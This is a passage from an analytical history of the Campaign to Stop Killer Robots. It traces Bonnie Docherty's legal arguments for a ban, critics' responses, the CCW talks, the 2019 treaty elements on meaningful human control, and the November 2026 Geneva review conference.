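Other members seem to have supplied much of the new material. Sharkey had listed a robot arms race among his concerns at the conference, and in the launch statement he warned that enemies could hack, jam or fool these weapons. Williams said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". The campaign put her statement near the top, whereas Docherty had argued mainly from the likely harm to civilians. The change was sensible because Schmitt and Wittes's best counterexamples were cases where a machine might do less harm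 than a person, and these do not answer an objection of principle.

Nobody recorded why the campaign left out weapons reviews and the code of conduct. Existing law already requires reviews of many states, so they may have seemed too similar to the alternative that opponents of a ban were offering. Wareham's record of the conference mentions the code only as a topic for research. Within days, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, included both in a report, asking states to be open about how they review weapons and developers to write codes of conduct. The campaign came to support better reviews when it urged governments to endorse his four recommendations to states, which did not include the code.

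### Why a ban and not regulation

Docherty gave her reasons for supporting a ban in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018). She argued that once these weapons exist, dictators and "rogue actors" will inevitably get hold of them, and that people who favour regulation assume every user will follow the rules. She also thought a ban would stigmatise the weapons, which could influence even countries that refused to join the treaty. She cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent and called it very effective.

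The argument about lawless users is stronger as an argument about supply than about obedience, because a dictator who would break a rule about use would presumably break a ban as well. If law-abiding countries never build the weapons, there are fewer for anyone else to buy, steal or copy. A related point from Docherty's workshop in London was that a special treaty could cover development and production, while the laws of war deal mainly with use.

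The laser ban is a weaker precedent than she suggested, because it covered one narrow kind of weapon, while autonomy could be added to many kinds. Goose himself told the London conference that campaigners were trying to stop "a new method of warfare", and that advanced militaries saw greater autonomy as the future of warfare.

Paul Scharre, who had worked on policy for autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, thought the campaign should not have started by demanding a treaty. He told the same podcast that this demand makes many countries "dig in their heels" before they have worked out what they are opposing. He would have asked first what part humans should play in decisions to kill, and only later whether to make the answer legally binding. He also doubted that public pressure would work as it had against landmines and cluster munitions, which were killing and maiming people every day.

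But Scharre's history of arms control lends some support to Docherty's preference for a ban over regulation. The European powers kept large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against one another on the battlefield. Their attempt to spare cities from bombing failed after an off-course German aircraft bombed central London by mistake and Churchill retaliated against Berlin. Scharre concluded that simple prohibitions last better than conditional ones. He therefore doubted that a rule allowing autonomous weapons only outside populated areas, such as in Schmitt's remote desert, would survive in combat.

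The British delegate, Chris Lomax, told the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013 that the UK had no plans to support a ban because existing international law was sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons. This position relies on each government to review its own weapons honestly. Heyns (2013) pointed out in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that nobody can oblige states to disclose the results of these reviews. Other countries would have little way of knowing whether a weapon had passed a proper review.

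The UK's statement fits Scharre's prediction in one respect, since the UK opposed a ban the first time states debated the subject. But the demand for a ban did not stop governments from agreeing to talk in 2013.

### From Heyns's report to the CCW mandate

The UN posted Heyns's report online on 26 April, three days after the London launch. He asked states to adopt national moratoria on the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on an international framework. He also wanted a panel of experts to report within a year.

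This was less than the campaign wanted, because a moratorium is temporary and his list did not expressly include development. Heyns also thought such robots might comply with the laws of war in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. But he called it an "overriding consideration" whether machines should have the power to kill anyone, including enemy fighters. If the answer was no, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify using them.

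Heyns cited "Losing Humanity" as an example of the case for a complete ban and consulted members of the campaign while preparing his report, but he would almost certainly have taken up the subject without Docherty. New York University had hosted an expert consultation for him in October 2012, before her report appeared, and his predecessor, Alston, had asked for an expert group in 2010.

When Heyns presented his findings on 30 May, states discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum for the first time. The campaign later counted 20 participating states, which matches the transcript in Wareham (2013), *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, of 19 national statements and one by Argentina for the Latin American and Caribbean group. Pakistan supported a ban, and Sierra Leone and Cuba backed the moratorium. Only the UK openly opposed a ban. The United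 States said that some of its missile defences, such as Aegis and Patriot, already met Heyns's basic definition in one of their operating modes.

The United States, the UK and the European Union wanted to continue the discussion outside the Human Rights Council. Brazil and France suggested the CCW. By the end of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee meeting in October, another 15 states had spoken on the issue for the first time. The next month Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador chairing the annual CCW meeting, proposed a mandate for talks. Eighteen states responded and none objected. On 15 November 2013 the treaty's 117 member states agreed by consensus to hold a four-day meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in 2014. By then the campaign had 48 member organisations in 23 countries, about twice as many as at its launch.

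In its review of the year, the campaign said it could claim "much of the credit" for drawing attention to these weapons. There is decent evidence that it helped. Human Rights Watch briefed diplomats from 13 countries on 19 April, and members sent letters to foreign ministers in at least 14 countries. Eight of the 13 countries at the briefing appear in Wareham's transcript of the May debate. Some may have attended the briefing because they were already interested, so the overlap does not show how much the lobbying changed.

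The University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* credits Heyns for the debate itself. The university employed him, but it was right, since states were responding to a report he had presented to the council. France proposed the mandate, which any member of the CCW could have blocked. In November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic prepared a memorandum for the delegates, *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*. The delegates agreed to discuss the weapons but did not commit to negotiating a treaty.

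## How the demands changed, 2014 to 2026

The CCW experts first met in May 2014. Docherty and her students at the clinic kept writing for the debate, often in time for a round of talks. They also went to Geneva, and Wareham (2018) used their notes when she compiled the campaign's record of the April 2018 meeting. Docherty's papers filled several gaps in "Losing Humanity", and in 2019 she drafted a new version of the campaign's main demand.

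### New arguments for the ban

Participants in Docherty's London workshop had wanted the campaign to use human rights law, which also applies outside war. She made the case for this in Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, published in May 2014. Under that law, police may kill only when it is necessary to protect life, other means have failed, and the force is proportionate to the threat. Docherty doubted that a robot could meet these conditions. Human officers can sometimes end a standoff by talking, and she thought a weapon was unlikely to be able to do the same. She added that someone facing an armed machine might not know how to behave and could look threatening by accident.

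The doubt about talking is out of date, since software can now hold a persuasive conversation. The point about frightened people still applies because it concerns how humans react to machines. Docherty also argued on grounds of dignity that a machine should not decide to end a life, because it cannot understand the value of one. Better technology does not weaken that objection, though it does weaken much of "Losing Humanity". The campaign's 2019 treaty paper relies on the dignity argument and covers policing as well as war.

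Docherty's *Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015) devotes 38 pages to the accountability gap, which had been one part of the 2012 report. It argues that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel "could all escape liability" (Human Rights Watch press release, 2015). Docherty had already argued in 2014 that the rule holding commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes is poorly suited to robots, and that American law generally protects defence contractors from lawsuits over weapon design.

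Docherty's claim about responsibility became more cautious. In 2012 she found "no fair and effective way" to assign it. In the 2019 treaty paper she wrote that holding a person liable would be "legally difficult and arguably unjust". The later claim is easier to defend against Schmitt, who had listed several cases in which a commander or programmer would plainly be guilty.

Docherty became bolder about the Martens Clause. In 2012 she wrote that fully autonomous weapons "might contravene" it, but "Heed the Call", which Human Rights Watch published in August 2018, said they would violate both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. She now had more evidence about public conscience. According to Human Rights Watch (2018), 26 countries had endorsed a ban, and the UN's African Group had called it "against public conscience" to let machines decide who lives or dies. In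 her chapter for Human Rights Watch (2020), Docherty cited a poll in which 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries opposed the weapons.

This is good evidence of widespread unease, but it does not answer Schmitt's objection that the clause only fills gaps between treaties. Docherty answered him better in the same chapter by arguing that such a gap exists, because the people who wrote the existing rules expected humans to apply them. The campaign keeps "Heed the Call" in its online library, but the clause does not appear in the 2019 treaty paper.

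### How human control joined the ban

The campaign's founders wanted a principle of human control as well as a ban. Article 36 gave the principle its usual name, meaningful human control, and Docherty gradually adopted the phrase. In 2012 she defined the weapons as firing "without human intervention". In 2014 she wrote "without meaningful human intervention", and the opening of "Mind the Gap", quoted by Digital Trends, has "without meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch and the clinic published a paper on the concept in April 2016, which Stop Killer Robots' *Reviewing the Record* (2019) lists among their reports.

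The new wording covered weapons whose operators, like those of C-RAM, have too little time to intervene. Docherty had needed a special category for such weapons in 2012, but they fail the new standard without one. She preferred "control" to the Pentagon's "judgment" because it is stronger and already familiar in international law.

The phrase was also useful in diplomacy. In 2018, 26 countries wanted a ban, and dozens more had spoken of the need for human control. Human Rights Watch presented that need as common ground for starting negotiations. That October, in *Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, Docherty (2018) called a requirement of meaningful human control "effectively the same as a prohibition" on weapons that lack it.

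That is nearly true of using a weapon but less true of building one. A rule that soldiers must control their weapons does not stop a factory from making weapons that can work without human control. Some weapons can operate either way. A drone might need approval before each attack, then attack without it after a change of settings. Banning every such drone would go further than most states would accept, but allowing them all would make the ban easy to evade.

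In March 2019 the campaign was still asking mainly for a prohibition. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2019), it called for a treaty to ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and to enshrine the principle that states should maintain such control. The statement did not cover how the treaty would treat weapons that were neither clearly banned nor clearly safe.

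### The treaty paper of November 2019

Docherty addressed those weapons in Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which she prepared "with the support of her law students", according to a note at the end. In her 2020 chapter, she credited the clinic with drafting the elements and the campaign with adopting them. International Human Rights Clinic (2020) names six students who contributed research, analysis and writing. It also describes about a year of work with the campaign, during which the team consulted lawyers, ethicists and technology experts.

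Docherty led the drafting, but footnotes credit Moyes, of Article 36, for the way the paper defines its scope and for the proposal to ban weapons that target people. The paper is still the clearest evidence of her influence on the campaign, because in it she was writing the campaign's own position. She had written "Losing Humanity" for Human Rights Watch and Harvard, and the campaign had borrowed from it.

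The proposed treaty would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing data from sensors. States would have three main obligations:

- They would maintain meaningful human control over all use of force, including by police.
- They would not develop, produce or use weapons that by their nature lack such control, for example because machine learning has made them too complex for users to understand. This ban could also cover weapons that select people as targets, even under human control.
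- They would use all other weapons covered by the treaty only with meaningful human control.

Docherty divided meaningful human control into several components. Some concern the operator, who should understand the weapon and its surroundings and have enough time to think. Others concern the machine, which should behave predictably and let a person intervene after activation. The rest limit how long the weapon operates, over what area and against which targets. No single component would be enough, and she left it to negotiators to decide which ones the treaty should require. The boundary she had left open in 2012 was still unsettled, but states now had specific components to negotiate.

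The third obligation was a concession to her early critics. "Losing Humanity" would apparently have banned both Schmitt's desert robot and Wittes's submarine hunter. Under the 2019 proposal, either could be lawful if its operator understood it well and confined it to a small enough area for a short enough time. Wittes's hovering robot could still be banned, because states could ban any weapon that selects people as targets.

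In August 2018 UNA-UK (2018), a member organisation, still described the campaign's aim as a "pre-emptive ban on the development, production, and use of fully autonomous weapons". The change in policy can be dated to Stop Killer Robots' guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), which made the ban one part of a larger proposed treaty. *Stopping Killer Robots* added that systems "not prohibited should be subject to positive obligations to ensure meaningful human control".

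Positive obligations depend on every user following the rules, and Docherty had earlier objected to regulation because it makes that assumption. A government might respect a geographic limit in peacetime and drop it when it starts losing a war. Keeping an absolute ban on the weapons she considered worst reduced this problem but did not remove it.

Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that states at the CCW's 2020 meeting had proposed a mix of prohibitions and regulations that "echoed" the campaign's elements. It was assessing the reception of its own proposal, and states could have reached a similar compromise without that proposal. Still, states plainly found the new structure easier to discuss than a single ban.

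Some states worried that the technology was too new and changed too fast for a treaty. Docherty answered them in "New Weapons, Proven Precedent", published in October 2020, by finding a legal or policy precedent for each proposed element of a treaty. The campaign also added this report to its library. She was then senior arms researcher at Human Rights Watch and associate director of armed conflict and civilian protection at the International Human Rights Clinic, according to the clinic's *Shared Concerns, Desire for Human Control Should Spur Regulation*.

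### Critics, a new coordinator and a new name

In May 2020 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer published "How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots", which compares the campaign with the efforts to ban landmines and blinding lasers. They argued that campaigners had copied strategies from those successes without adapting them to a different problem. A landmine is a recognisable object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon. They recommended that the campaign emphasise human dignity, seek a positive requirement of human control and change its choice of forum.

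Much of this criticism was accurate in 2013 but outdated by 2020. Docherty had been making arguments based on human dignity since 2014, and her treaty paper had proposed a general obligation to maintain human control six months earlier. The criticism of the forum was more damaging, because the campaign was still putting most of its effort into the CCW, which decides by consensus.

Docherty was coming to the same view. In her June 2020 chapter she wrote that it was time to consider an independent process, like those for landmines and cluster munitions, or a treaty negotiated through the UN General Assembly. In November 2022 Human Rights Watch and the clinic published a full report on the question, *An Agenda for Action*. It recommended talks with a common purpose, decisions by vote, firm deadlines and room for everyone affected to take part. The report amounts to a partial reply to Rosert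 and Sauer, and it largely concedes their point about the forum.

By then Wareham had stepped down as coordinator. She handed over to the campaign's staff in March 2021, when the pandemic hastened her long-planned move home to New Zealand, but she remained at Human Rights Watch. In her farewell, she wrote that the coalition had grown to 172 organisations in 62 countries, and she still called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By November 2021 it was using the shorter name Stop Killer Robots.

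After the handover, Docherty extended her 2014 argument to privacy, peaceful assembly and discrimination in "A Hazard to Human Rights" (2025). The campaign also warns about discrimination, but it has done so since at least the 2019 treaty paper, so the overlap is weak evidence that it drew on her 2025 report.

### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's expert group finished its work in September 2026. Its final report was weaker than many states had wanted, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". Human Rights Watch wanted the review conference in November to start talks on a binding treaty. Days before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

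Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. A Reuters report published by The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026), put the number at around 100 and listed the United States, Russia and Israel among the states opposed.

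EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

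Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and delegates had to hold much of the conference informally. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, described the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). According to Løvold, a draft at about two in the morning included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

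A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. On 21 November the conference agreed that states would "elaborate" an instrument and that experts would report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed, leaving no mention of the two-part structure that the campaign had sought since 2019.

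Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people might focus on its shortcomings. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

The delay matters more than it would have in 2013. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. The campaign now calls for "new international law to ensure human control over force", while its petition still asks for a treaty banning killer robots.

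Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW, as Docherty had suggested in 2020. Russia could not veto a treaty negotiated elsewhere, but both Russia and the United States could refuse to join it, so its effect would depend heavily on the stigma that Docherty expects a ban to create.
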